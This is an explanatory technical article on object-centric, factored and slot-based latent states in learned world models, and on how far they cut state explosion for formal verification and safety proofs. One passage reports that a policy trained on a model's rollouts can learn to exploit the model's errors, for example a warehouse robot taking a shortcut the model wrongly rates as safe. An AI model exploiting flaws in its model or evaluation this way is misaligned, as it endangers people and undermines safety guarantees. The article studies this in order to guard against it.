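# Object-centric and factored latent states as a way to make learned world models small enough to verify

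## World models, state explosion and the idea of object slots

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Robots, game-playing programs and driving systems use world models to try out actions before taking them. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, many of them useless for deciding where to go, so world models usually predict a latent state instead of the camera image itself. The latent state is the internal vector or set of vectors in which the model stores the state of the environment. An encoder, a neural network that compresses observations, produces it from the image. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes an influential early system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that compressed images of this size into 32 numbers. A second network, the dynamics model,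 predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses "world model" in a second sense. A network contains a world model in this sense if some simple function can translate its internal activity into a simplified picture of the world, such as the position of a robot vacuum cleaner on a floor plan. This definition leaves out the effects of actions, and a network that predicts well can fail to meet it. A proof about what an agent will do has to account for the effects of its actions, so verification needs a world model in the predictive sense.

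*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain, and that without a world model, proofs can only cover how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, nobody can tell from a robot's motor command alone whether it will injure a worker. The paper proposes combining a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee is only as good as the model, and the paper grades world models from 0 to 5, with a trained black-box simulator at level 1 and a formally verified abstraction of the laws of physics at level 4. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists both world models with formal guarantees and methods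 for building systems out of smaller verified components as research directions. Learned models would serve both aims if they represented separate objects in parts that really were separate.

### What a verifier does with a finite model

Take a warehouse floor on which five carts move about. The property to prove is that no two carts ever occupy the same place.

A verifier is a program that checks whether every behaviour of a model satisfies a stated property, or whether the probability of satisfying it is within a stated bound. The classic kind is the model checker. *Turing Lecture*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes its three components: a language for stating properties over time, an encoding of the system as states and transitions, and an exhaustive search through the states. When the property fails, most model checkers return a counterexample, a run of the system that violates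 the property.

An exhaustive search of this kind needs a finite set of states, but a cart's position on a floor is a pair of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. The verifier therefore works on an abstraction, a finite model whose states each represent many states of the original, built so that what is proved about it also holds for the original. The usual method is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state. For stochastic systems, the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes partitioning the states and inputs into cells, picking a representative point in each, and computing the probability of moving from one cell to another. This is one of several approaches. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) starts from camera images and aims for a compact latent state in which reachability analysis, the computation of the set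 of states a system can reach, is tractable.

Clarke and colleagues give three conditions for a mapping from real states to abstract ones. The real starting state must map to the abstract starting state. Whenever the real system can go from state s to state t, the abstraction must have a transition from the image of s to the image of t. Each real state and its image must also agree on the labels that matter for the property being checked, such as "collision". Under these conditions, any property about all possible futures that is proved for the abstraction also holds for the real system. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, put the safety case in terms of sets. The set of abstract trajectories contains every real one, so if no abstract trajectory touches the unsafe region, no real one does.

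The abstraction can fail the check even when the real system is safe. Suppose a cart in cell 7 may stay there or roll into cell 8, depending on its exact position. The abstraction has to allow both moves. If a second cart can also enter cell 8, the verifier will report a collision, even if on the real floor the first cart is always at the back of cell 7 when the second one passes. Clarke and colleagues call this a spurious counterexample, and the standard remedy is to refine the abstraction (here, by splitting cell 7) and run the check again. Smaller cells reduce these false alarms but take more computation to search, while a single cell for the whole floor would allow every move, so the check could prove nothing.

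### Five carts, 500 local states, ten billion joint states

Suppose the floor has 100 cells and each cart occupies one. A local state is the state of a single factor, here the cell of one cart, so five carts have 5 × 100 = 500 local states in total. A joint state fixes the positions of all five carts at once, so there are 100^5 = 10^10 joint states. Adding a sixth cart adds 100 local states but multiplies the number of joint states by 100. This exponential growth in the number of joint states as variables or objects are added is called state explosion.

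Clarke and colleagues give the general rule that n processes with m states each may have m^n states together. No method avoids this growth in the worst case, assuming that the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ, as nearly everyone in the field believes. They estimate that a checker that stores states one by one may handle around 10^6 of them, which is as many as three carts have together.

Greater accuracy worsens the state explosion. Halving the side of every cell turns 100 cells into 400, which multiplies the number of local states by 4, from 500 to 2,000, and the number of joint states by 4^5 = 1,024. Better-shaped cells would not help much. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer treat an abstraction as a form of lossy compression and, for deterministic systems without control inputs, derive a lower bound on the average squared deviation between abstract and real trajectories. For an n-dimensional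 state, the bound falls as the number of cells to the power −2/n, so halving the typical deviation requires 2^n times as many cells. Five carts with two floor coordinates each make n = 10, so the factor is again 2^10 = 1,024.

A collision involves at least two carts, so checking the carts one at a time, without forming the joint states, cannot detect it. None of the 500 local states is unsafe by itself, but 965,497,600 of the joint states, nearly one in ten, put at least two carts in the same cell.

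A factored state is a list of variables, each with its own range of values and its own rule for how it changes. Writing the warehouse this way shrinks the description by an amount that depends on coupling, which is how much one factor's next state depends on the current state of other factors. The table below gives the number of probabilities that a model of the carts has to store, for one fixed way of driving them.

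| Quantity | Five carts | Six carts |
|---|---|---|
| Local states | 500 | 600 |
| Joint states | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Probabilities in one undivided table (joint state to joint state) | 10^20 | 10^24 |
| Factored, each cart's next cell depends on its own cell | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Factored, it depends on its own cell and that of one other cart | 5 × 10^6 | 6 × 10^6 |
| Factored, it depends on the cells of all carts | 5 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^14 |

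With sparse coupling, where each factor depends on few others, each new factor adds to the size of the description instead of multiplying it. The description under full coupling is still far smaller than the undivided table, but it also grows exponentially with the number of factors. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) treats the fully coupled case and exponentially reduces the number of probabilities to estimate and store by splitting up only the next state. The method requires the random disturbances on different variables to be independent of each other. Two carts that skid on the same patch of oil would break that assumption, since the chance of both skidding is no longer the product of the separate chances.

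Factoring a model does not change its number of joint states. Nazeri and colleagues state that factored representations keep the joint abstract state space and only store its transitions compactly, which does not automatically make planning tractable. For a widely used class of properties, a checker that goes through the states explicitly takes time proportional to the number of joint states, so factoring does not speed it up. But Clarke and colleagues also report checks on systems with more than 10^20 states, and later more than 10^120, using data structures that exploit regularities in huge sets of states instead of listing every member. Proof effort therefore need not follow either the joint count or the local count. The central question about factored world models is whether a description that grows by addition can be turned into a proof whose effort also grows by addition, or at least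 stays well below the joint count.

### Four ways to store the carts

So far, each cart has had a name and coordinates. A network that learns from images is given neither, so its designers have to decide how to structure its latent state.

A monolithic latent is a single vector with no part assigned in advance to any object. It might hold the five carts as 32 numbers, each of which changes a little when any cart moves. A factored latent state is a list of variables, which need not correspond to objects. It would hold, say, five cell numbers for the carts and a sixth variable for whether the loading door is open. Slots are a kind of factored state in which each of several vectors is meant to describe exactly one object. The carts would occupy five vectors of the same format, with no cart assigned to a particular vector in advance. A relational latent state adds explicit links between the parts,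 so it would hold five slots and a record of which carts are close enough to block each other.

In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) writes the relational kind as an update rule in which each component's next value depends on its present value, the values of the components in its neighbourhood, and the action. Verification is easier when that neighbourhood is small. If it includes every other object, a model of N objects must handle on the order of N² pairwise interactions (ten pairs for five carts), which Zidan and colleagues count among the weaknesses of slots.

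Researchers introduced slots for purposes other than verification. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their use for detecting and tracking objects in video and for predicting how objects will move and interact, in most cases with slots that a network learns from unlabeled images. Kim argues for slots on the grounds that a single vector may predict well but still be hard to inspect, search over or intervene on. Kim also notes that slots help most when the factorization matches the causal units of the environment. Carts on a floor meet this demanding condition about as well as anything does, but spilled liquid does not meet it.

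### Clean factorization, and why a verifier is so particular about it

The true states of the five carts are x1 to x5, and the slots that the encoder produces are z1 to z5. The latent state is a clean factorization if, in every situation the proof covers, each z is a function of a single x, with a different cart for each slot. Leakage is information about one object that appears in the slot of another. In principle, a simple test for leakage is to move cart 2, leave cart 1 where it is, and see whether cart 1's slot changes.

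Leakage is easy to confuse with coupling. If cart 1 brakes because cart 2 is in its way, the next state of cart 1 depends on cart 2. This is coupling, and it belongs in the model because the carts really do interact in the warehouse. Leakage is an encoder error, such as when the slot for cart 1 changes while cart 1 is standing still.

Leakage can invalidate a proof. Suppose engineers divide the values of slot 1 into 100 cells and write a transition table in which its next cell depends only on its present cell. With leakage, a move by cart 2 can push slot 1 into a cell that the table rules out. The model then makes a transition that the abstraction lacks, which violates the second of Clarke and colleagues' conditions, so their theorem no longer applies. The engineers could make the proof sound again by letting slot 1 depend on cart 2 as well, but each added dependence multiplies that slot's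 part of the table by 100. With enough leakage, they would need the fully coupled table, which has 5 × 10^12 entries.

A planner can tolerate much of this because it observes the world again after each action and can correct its course. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in Go and chess with a latent state trained only to predict reward, value and its own choice of moves, with no requirement to represent the pieces separately. A video predictor can tolerate even more, since its score is usually an average over many frames, and a slot that goes wrong in one frame out of ten thousand hardly changes the average.

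For the verifier, one joint state in ten thousand means a million out of 10^10, and a collision in any of them makes the claim "no two carts ever collide" false. Agents don't reach such states only by chance, because a policy trained on a model's own rollouts can learn to exploit the model's errors, as Zidan and colleagues describe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that is trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut that promises high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contained none of the forklift traffic there. This error is in the predicted dynamics rather than the slots, but it likewise adds little to the model's average error and occurs in a place the robot has a reason to go. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey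 of risks and defences, states that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer that a world model is safe.

Small errors also add up over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent for an error rate of one in a thousand and 99.9 per cent for one in a million.

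The slots do not have to be perfect, as long as their errors have a known bound. The abstractions of Nazeri and colleagues store an upper and a lower bound for each probability, valid at every point of a cell with a stated confidence, and a verifier can use the worst value within those bounds. An error of known maximum size therefore makes the result less precise but does not invalidate the proof. A low average error on test images does not provide such a bound.

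### Where the structure should come from

Researchers in formal verification mostly assume the structure is known. Engineers can say which variables affect which, and abstraction scales when the finite model uses that knowledge. Researchers in object-centric learning hold that a network can find the objects by itself, as slots, from pixels alone. Others think the network shouldn't have to discover the objects, and would supply them from outside. Some expect large networks without built-in slots to separate the factors of the world on their own, as a by-product of learning to predict.

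These views differ on whether a smaller description gives a smaller proof, and on whether any theorem guarantees that learned parts match real objects. They also differ on whether slots in trained models isolate objects, especially when the objects move and touch, and on what evidence a verifier would need before relying on those slots.

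## The view that known structure makes abstraction scale

The engineers who lay out a warehouse know how many carts it has before any network is given an image of it. They also know that a cart brakes for the one in front of it but not for one at the far end of the hall. Researchers in planning and formal verification have built on this sort of knowledge since the late 1980s. Their case is strong because anyone who knows which variables affect which can work out the size of a model before building it, and can often prove how far its abstraction may differ from the real system.

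### A transition law as a product of small tables

Planning researchers usually describe a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a transition law, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. In a factored MDP the state is a list of variables, and the transition law splits along the same lines. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) gives the usual definition. Every variable i has a scope Z_i, which lists the state variables and actions that influence its next value. It also has a table P_i, which holds the probability of each next value for each setting of the scope. The probability of a complete next state s′ is then a product:

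P(s′ | x) = P_1(s′[1] | x[Z_1]) × P_2(s′[2] | x[Z_2]) × … × P_d(s′[d] | x[Z_d])

Here x is the current state together with the action, and x[Z_i] is the part of x in the scope of variable i. If cart 1 rolls forward with probability 0.9 and cart 2 with probability 0.5, both roll forward with probability 0.45. As long as the scopes stay small, the description grows only polynomially in d, the number of variables.

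A dynamic Bayesian network is the same model drawn as a graph. *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2020) traces the idea to work by Dean and Kanazawa in 1989. The graph shows each variable twice, at the present step and at the next, with an arrow from each present variable to every next-step variable it influences. The arrows that enter a next-step variable make up its scope, so every missing arrow makes a table smaller. A common example is a production line, where a machine's next state depends on its neighbours but not on machines further along, however long the line is. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020), which uses this example, also states the underlying assumption that the agent knows the scopes in advance.

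### What sparse coupling saves on the warehouse floor

If the five carts move in single file and each reacts only to the cart directly ahead, each cart's table needs a row for every combination of its own cell and the cell of the cart ahead, and a column for each of its 100 possible next cells. The five tables together have at most 5 × 100² × 100 = 5 × 10^6 entries, compared with 10^20 in the undivided matrix.

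If every cart reacts to all the others, each table needs 100^5 rows and the total rises to 5 × 10^12 entries, a million times more for the same carts and variables. With twenty carts, the single-file tables have about 2 × 10^7 entries and the fully coupled ones 2 × 10^43. The saving that matters for state explosion therefore comes from sparse coupling, which a latent state with one slot per object doesn't automatically have.

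The single-file example is limited because a scope in a factored MDP is the same in every state. That suits a production line, but on an open floor cart 1 may eventually meet any of the other four, so its scope has to include them all, even if it is usually near none of them. Under the literal definition, five carts on an open floor still need the full 5 × 10^12 entries.

Engineers can often handle this case because they know how the variables matter as well as which ones do. *Abstractions for Symbolic Controller Synthesis are Composable* (Kim and Arcak, 2018) builds an abstraction out of small modules, each of which computes one intermediate quantity. It proves that valid abstractions of the modules, once connected, form a valid abstraction of the whole system. This requires only that types match at every connection and that any circular dependence include a time delay.

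Suppose that a cart's next move depends only on its own cell and on whether something blocks it. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of carts, one module with 100 × 100 entries can record whether the second cart blocks the first. For each cart, another module with 100 × 2 × 100 entries can record the possible next cells, given its current cell and whether it is blocked. That comes to 300,000 entries, plus a few for combining the answers, even though every cart still depends on every other. The entries record only whether a move is possible, not its probability. Connecting the modules may also add moves that the real carts cannot make, which makes the abstraction less precise but keeps it sound. An explicit table still needs memory exponential in the number of a module's inputs, as Kim and Arcak point out, so the savings depend on someone knowing how to keep the modules small.

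Known structure also reduces the experience that a learning agent needs. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, measure this by regret, the reward an agent forgoes while learning. With S states and A actions, an algorithm that must work on every MDP will need on the order of S × A steps on some of them before it can guarantee a near-optimal policy. If each of the five single-file carts can either go or wait, there are 2^5 = 32 joint actions and S × A is 3.2 × 10^11, which is about ten thousand years at one step per second. When the factored structure is known, Osband and Van Roy prove a regret bound that grows polynomially with the number of parameters in the tables, which is about 10^7 for these carts.

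### From small tables to a safety probability

A compact model is useful for verification only if the verification method can work with its compact form. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar (2015), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes*, developed such a method for systems with continuous variables and random disturbances. It computes the probability that the system stays inside a safe set A for N steps.

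Earlier methods cut the whole n-dimensional safe set into cells and stored the full cell-to-cell matrix. The 2015 method treats each dimension separately:

1. It projects the safe set onto each axis, cuts the projection into bins, and picks a representative point in every bin.
2. It draws the dynamic Bayesian network from the system's equations.
3. For each variable, it computes the probability of landing in each bin, given the representative values of the variables in its scope. One extra value stands for "outside the safe range", and a run that gets there never returns.

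Like the factored abstractions of Nazeri and colleagues, this method requires the disturbances on different variables to be independent. If some disturbances are linked, the method can merge the affected variables into one block and treat the blocks as independent, but merging makes the tables much larger. If carts 3 and 4 of the single file skid on the same patch of oil, their joint table needs 100³ rows (for carts 2, 3 and 4) and 100² columns, which is 10^10 entries instead of 2 × 10^6 for two separate tables. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, a change of coordinates can make the disturbances independent without merging. However, the new coordinates mix carts 3 and 4, and the coupling between mixtures may not stay sparse.

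The main theorem bounds the difference between the true safety probability and the computed one:

error ≤ M · N · vol(A Δ Ā) + N · (O_1 δ_1 + O_2 δ_2 + … + O_n δ_n)

In the second term, δ_i is the width of the widest bin on axis i. The weight O_i measures how strongly variable i influences the next values of all the variables, itself included, and a missing arrow contributes nothing to it. Discretization errors therefore add up over the dimensions, and an engineer can save effort by using wide bins for a variable with little influence. The first term accounts for the error from replacing A with Ā, a set built from whole boxes. In this term, vol(A Δ Ā) is the volume of the region where the two sets differ, and M is the largest value of the transition density in that region. The term vanishes if A is itself a box, for example when each variable has to stay within its own range. "No two carts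 collide" does not describe a box, because the forbidden region runs diagonally through the space of positions, so a collision proof has to account for both terms.

Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Abate, Katoen, Lygeros and Prandini, which grids the safe set uniformly and ignores structure. The test system was a chain in which each variable's next value is the sum of its present value, the present value of the variable before it, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Every variable has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps, and the computed probability may be off by at most 0.2. The table below shows the resources each method needs for chains of four and eight variables. The row on joint cells is calculated from the number of bins per variable, about 8,500 and 18,000.

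| Quantity | Four variables | Eight variables |
|---|---|---|
| Stored probabilities, undivided matrix | 4.8 × 10^43 | 3.5 × 10^128 |
| Stored probabilities, factored tables | 1.8 × 10^12 | 4.2 × 10^13 |
| Operations, undivided matrix | 1.1 × 10^45 | 9.5 × 10^129 |
| Operations, factored tables | 3.5 × 10^21 | 3.4 × 10^40 |
| Joint cells in the factored method | about 5 × 10^15 | about 10^34 |

With four variables, the factored method stores about 31 orders of magnitude fewer numbers. About 12 of those orders come from its tighter error bound, which requires 8,500 bins per variable instead of the 290,000 required by the older bound. The other 19 come from the factored tables.

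The tables grow polynomially, but the number of operations still grows exponentially. Going from four variables to eight makes the tables 23 times larger and the computation about 10^19 times longer. A machine that performs 10^18 operations per second would finish the four-variable check in about an hour and the eight-variable check in about 10^15 years. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues make a modest claim for their method, which they expect to handle systems of at least twice the dimension with the same resources.

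In the single-file cart example, the exponential growth in computation comes from summing over joint states. The check works backwards from the last time step. For each joint state, it computes the probability of staying safe for the remaining steps by summing over all possible next joint states. Done directly, this takes 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^20 multiplications per time step. The sum-product algorithm, which the 2015 method borrows from the theory of Bayesian networks, avoids multiplying the tables out into the full matrix. It sums over the next cell of one cart, stores the intermediate result, and moves on to the next cart. Starting with the lead cart, every intermediate result has 10^10 entries and each entry is a sum of 100 terms, so five carts take 5 × 10^12 multiplications. Starting from the back takes about 80 times as many because the intermediate results then depend on six variables,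 so the method includes a greedy rule for choosing the order.

This is twenty million times less work than the direct sum. But the final answer and each intermediate result still have one entry for every joint state. A sixth cart adds a million entries to the tables and makes every time step take 120 times as much computation.

The permitted error of 0.2 is also very loose for a safety claim, since a computed probability of 0.99 would guarantee only that the true probability is at least 0.79. Because the bound is linear in the bin width, an error of 0.002 requires 100 times as many bins on each axis. For the four-variable chain, that multiplies the size of the tables by 10^6 and the number of operations by 10^10.

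### Abstracting one subsystem at a time

For some systems, control theorists have avoided the joint computation altogether. They build a finite abstraction of each subsystem separately, connect the abstractions in the same way as the real subsystems, and prove that the abstract network stays close to the real one. Feedback makes this difficult, because a rounding error in one subsystem's abstraction reaches its neighbour as a slightly wrong input, and the neighbour's error then comes back. If errors grow as they travel around the loop, the abstract network soon no longer approximates the real one.

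Swikir and Zamani (2018), in *Compositional Synthesis of Finite Abstractions for Networks of Systems*, rule this out with a small-gain condition. They give each subsystem a function that bounds the distance between its real and abstract outputs. In the examples they work through, the function's value after one step is at most the largest of three amounts: a reduced copy of its previous value, a term for the mismatch in the inputs from neighbouring subsystems, and a constant for the discretization. A gain describes how strongly a mismatch in one subsystem affects another. The condition requires the gains around every closed loop of subsystems, applied in turn, to shrink any mismatch. The error of the whole network then depends on the largest subsystem error instead of the sum, so it need not grow with the size of the network.

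The case study is a circular building with 1,000 rooms. Each room has a heater and exchanges heat with its two neighbours, and every temperature has to stay between 19 and 21 degrees. With temperatures in steps of 0.01 degrees, a room has about 200 states in that range, and the building has more than 10^2300 joint states. On a desktop computer, constructing the abstraction of a room took 0.048 seconds and computing a controller for it took 0.001 seconds. Even if every room needed its own abstraction, the whole building would take less than a minute. With the constants given for the rooms, the gain between neighbours is at most about 0.96, just under the limit of 1. The abstract temperatures differ from the real ones by at most about 0.02 degrees, whether the building has three rooms or a thousand.

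This is the best evidence for the approach, because the effort grows additively. That result depends on two conditions that rooms meet more easily than carts do.

The first requirement is stability. Each subsystem needs a feedback law that makes two copies converge when they start in slightly different states and receive the same inputs. The temperatures of two copies of a room converge without a controller, because the warmer copy loses heat faster. Two freely rolling carts that start a metre apart and receive the same commands stay a metre apart, so a cart meets this requirement only with a controller that pulls it towards a target position.

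Second, the specification must decompose into one requirement per subsystem. A comfort range for every room does this. Swikir and Zamani design each room's controller by assuming that the other rooms stay within their own ranges, a technique known as assume-guarantee reasoning. The rule against collisions doesn't decompose because it applies to pairs of carts. A warehouse could replace it with a stricter rule that gives each cart its own zone, but this would forbid many harmless movements.

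Dense coupling can be as manageable as sparse coupling if it is weak. A second example in the same work connects each of 1,000 nodes to all the others, and abstracting a node takes 0.9 seconds. Each node responds to a weighted sum of the other 999, each with a weight of 0.1/999, so the total influence on a node stays the same however many nodes there are. The coupling between objects that push each other may be neither sparse nor weak, because contact forces are strong while they last.

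Small-gain conditions can fail as a network grows, because the combined strength of its connections generally depends on its size. *Compositional Abstraction for Networks of Control Systems* (Zamani and Arcak, 2016) replaces them with a condition from dissipativity theory, which treats the mismatch between a subsystem and its abstraction like stored energy. A matrix inequality then checks that the connections together do not add this energy faster than the subsystems lose it. For some patterns of connection, the condition holds for any number of subsystems and any gains. The resulting abstractions are continuous systems with fewer variables, so a model checker would still need a finite version. A later method uses dissipativity conditions to build finite abstractions. Swikir and Zamani compared it with their own method and found that its error rose with the number of subsystems, while the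 error of their method did not.

Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Compositional (In)finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems*, extend the small-gain approach to random disturbances. They apply it to 20 nonlinear subsystems, all connected to each other, with 100 variables in total, and reduce those variables to 20 before building the finite abstractions. They compare their approach with the 2015 method, which doesn't need the stability assumption but has an error bound that goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero. In the chain example, halving the noise makes that bound four times larger. A learned model of well-built carts on a dry floor would have very little noise, which is where the 2015 bound is weakest.

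*Compositional Abstraction-Based Synthesis for Interconnected Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and colleagues, 2020) drops the conditions on gains and stability. It allows the output of one abstraction to differ from the input of the next by up to a chosen tolerance, and derives the tolerance that keeps the combined abstraction valid. However, the combined abstraction ranges over the product of all the local state sets, so it again has to cover the joint states, and a larger tolerance makes the result more conservative. The same method could in principle handle leakage between learned slots by treating it as another mismatch with a known maximum.

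### Learning the factors from images

All these control results start from equations for each subsystem and a list of connections, but a robot with a camera has neither. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) point out in *From Pixels to Factors* that algorithms for factored MDPs learn from far fewer samples than others, but assume the factors are given. This assumption fails when the agent sees only high-dimensional observations.

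Learning theorists first solved a simpler version of the problem, without factors. In a block MDP, a small number m of hidden states generates the observations, and each observation can come from only one of them. An agent can then learn a decoder, a function from images to hidden states, and plan as if it saw the states directly. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm called HOMER does this with a number of samples polynomial in m, the number of actions, the length of an episode and the inverse of the permitted error. This is little help for the five carts, because m is 10^10.

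*Provable Rich Observation Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Latent States* (2021), by Misra, Liu and colleagues, extends this setting to hidden states made up of factors, such as the locations of objects. The agent sees only observations, such as camera images. The paper's algorithm, FactoRL, finds the factors by noise-contrastive learning, which trains a classifier to tell real data from artificially recombined data. If parts of an observation belong together, the classifier can detect that they have been recombined, and this reveals the structure. The number of samples FactoRL needs is polynomial in the number of factors and depends only very weakly on the size of the observation space. For the warehouse, the number of samples is therefore polynomial in 5 rather than in 10^10.

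This result connects known and learned structure by showing that an agent can discover a factored state space from observations without having to learn each joint state separately. It relies on two strong assumptions. The world must have a factored state, and every observation must contain enough information to decode that state. A cart hidden behind a shelf violates the second assumption, because the image is the same wherever the cart is behind the shelf.

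The guarantee that FactoRL runs in polynomial time also requires access to an efficient planning algorithm. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no such algorithm exists for factored models in general. The operation count in the 2015 study was exponential, and FactoRL leaves that exponential computation to the planner, which the theorem assumes is efficient.

Sample guarantees of this kind are also statistical, meaning that with enough data, the learner is very likely to be nearly right. A nearly right decoder may still misread a few rare images, so the guarantee does not provide the bound on errors that verification requires.

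## The view that object slots can be learned from pixels

FactoRL shows that an agent can in principle discover factors from observations. Researchers in object-centric learning try to do this in practice, mostly without theoretical guarantees. They train a network on unlabeled images or video and design it so that each slot comes to describe one object. They choose the number of slots but don't supply the objects' names, outlines or coordinates.

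Proponents of slots mainly argue that they let a network reuse what it learns. Once it has learned how one cart looks and moves, it can apply the same weights to an extra cart or to one of a new colour. A network with a monolithic latent may have to learn many combinations of carts separately. If this is right, models with slots should predict better, need less data and work on scenes not seen in training. Since 2025, several groups have tested these predictions against strong models without slots.

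### How Slot Attention divides an image

Most slot models rest on a module called Slot Attention. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, placed it on top of a convolutional network that turns an image into N feature vectors, one for each position on a grid. Slot Attention converts these N features into K slots. For the warehouse, K could be six, enough for five carts and the floor. The module works as follows:

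1. It draws a starting value for every slot at random from a single normal distribution. Training sets the mean and spread of this distribution, which all slots share.
2. Two learned linear maps, k and q, bring features and slots to a common length D. The match between feature i and slot j is M(i, j) = k(feature i) · q(slot j) / √D.
3. A softmax over the slots turns the matches into attention weights: A(i, j) = exp M(i, j) / (exp M(i, 1) + … + exp M(i, K)).
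4. Each slot receives a weighted mean of the features, after a third learned map v: u(j) = Σ_i A(i, j) v(feature i) / Σ_i A(i, j).
5. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that combines an old value with new information, computes the new slot j from the old slot j and u(j). Another small network refines the result.

Steps 2 to 5 run three times, with the same weights for every slot.

The softmax in step 3 steers the slots toward different objects. In ordinary attention, the weights of each slot add up to one across the features, so all six slots could settle on the same cart. Here the weights of each feature add up to one across the slots, so when one slot gains weight on a feature, the others lose it. Suppose a feature on cart 1 has a match of 3 with one slot and 0 with the other five. The first slot gets about 80 per cent of the weight and each of the others about 4 per cent. The update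 then moves the first slot closer to the features of cart 1, which usually raises its share in the next round.

The slots start from random values because two slots with identical starting values would get identical weights and identical updates, and would never separate. All the starting values come from the same distribution, so a user can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects and ran it with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten. Any slot can hold any cart, so the order of the slots has no meaning.

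The model is trained to reconstruct the image from its slots. A decoder turns each slot separately into a colour picture and a mask. A second softmax makes the masks add up to one at every pixel, and the sum of the pictures, weighted by their masks, is the reconstructed image. Training reduces the difference between this image and the original. Although this objective has no term for objects, slots can come to represent them because the slots are a narrow bottleneck and the pixels of one cart are easier to describe together than a mixture of pixels from two. The attention mechanism also contributes a lot. When Locatello and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network, slots matched objects far less well.

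A softmax weight is never exactly zero. In the example, five slots each take in 4 per cent of a feature that belongs to cart 1. Training can make this share tiny, but the architecture does not rule out leakage.

### Predicting the next slots from all current ones

In video, the encoder also has to keep each cart in the same slot. SAVi, a video version of Slot Attention, starts each frame from the previous frame's slots instead of from random values. A slot that held cart 2 in the previous frame already matches cart 2's features, so it usually binds to cart 2 again. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2025) and *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) both build world models for robot control on SAVi. The order of the slots can still change over time, so *Slot-MPC* pairs predicted slots with goal slots by distance before comparing them.

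Both systems predict the next slots with a transformer. In SOLD, one kind of attention combines each slot with its own past, and another combines all slots of the same time step. In simplified form, the second kind gives slot i the sum

r(i) = α(i, 1) v(z1) + … + α(i, K) v(zK)

The weights α(i, j) are positive, add up to one, and depend on how well slot i matches slot j. The network computes the next value of slot i from that slot's history, the weighted sum and the action. Training compares the predicted slots with those the encoder extracts from the real next frame, and compares the decoded image with the real image.

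Since the weights are positive, each cart's next state depends on every other cart, even one at the far end of the hall. In factored MDP terms, every scope contains all five carts. The system is fully coupled, but the network stays small because all pairs share the same parameters, so a sixth cart would add none.

SOLD's predictor also receives all earlier slots and actions. A verifier that works with states and transitions would have to include this history in the state, which would make the state set even larger.

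Some models use a graph network instead of a transformer. ObjectZero, the system that Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe, predicts each slot by the rule

next z(i) = node( z(i), a, Σ_{j ≠ i} edge(z(i), z(j), a) )

where a is the action and node and edge are small networks. Every slot again depends on all the others, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of slots. Each edge term involves only two slots, however, so the rule resembles the warehouse modules that record whether one cart blocks another. Those modules pass on a single bit. An edge term is a vector of real numbers, so a verifier would gain from this structure only if someone could show that a few coarse values of it are enough.

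### Recovering sparse interactions

Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, make sparse interaction an explicit part of the model. Their system, FIOC-WM, splits the state of each object into constants c, such as colour and mass, and variables d that change, such as position and velocity. Apart from noise, the variables of object i follow the rule

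next d(i) = f_self( d(i), c(i), a ) + Σ_{j in N(i)} f_inter( d(i), d(j), c(j) )

N(i) is the set of objects that interact with object i at that moment. The sum is empty while cart 1 is alone and has one term when cart 2 blocks it. The set can change at every step, whereas the scopes in an ordinary factored MDP are fixed.

Images do not show the links between objects, so FIOC-WM must infer them. One method computes a score for each pair of objects from their current states, then uses the score to sample whether the two are linked. Training favours links that help explain the data and penalises graphs that depart from a chosen prior.

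A second method comes from causal discovery. It predicts the next state of object j once with all objects as input and once without object i, and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

CMI(i, j) = E[ log ( p(next s(j) | a, all s) / p(next s(j) | a, all s except s(i)) ) ]

If the result exceeds a threshold, the model includes a link from i to j. This average can miss an influence that matters only in rare states, such as one cart's effect on another that it almost never meets.

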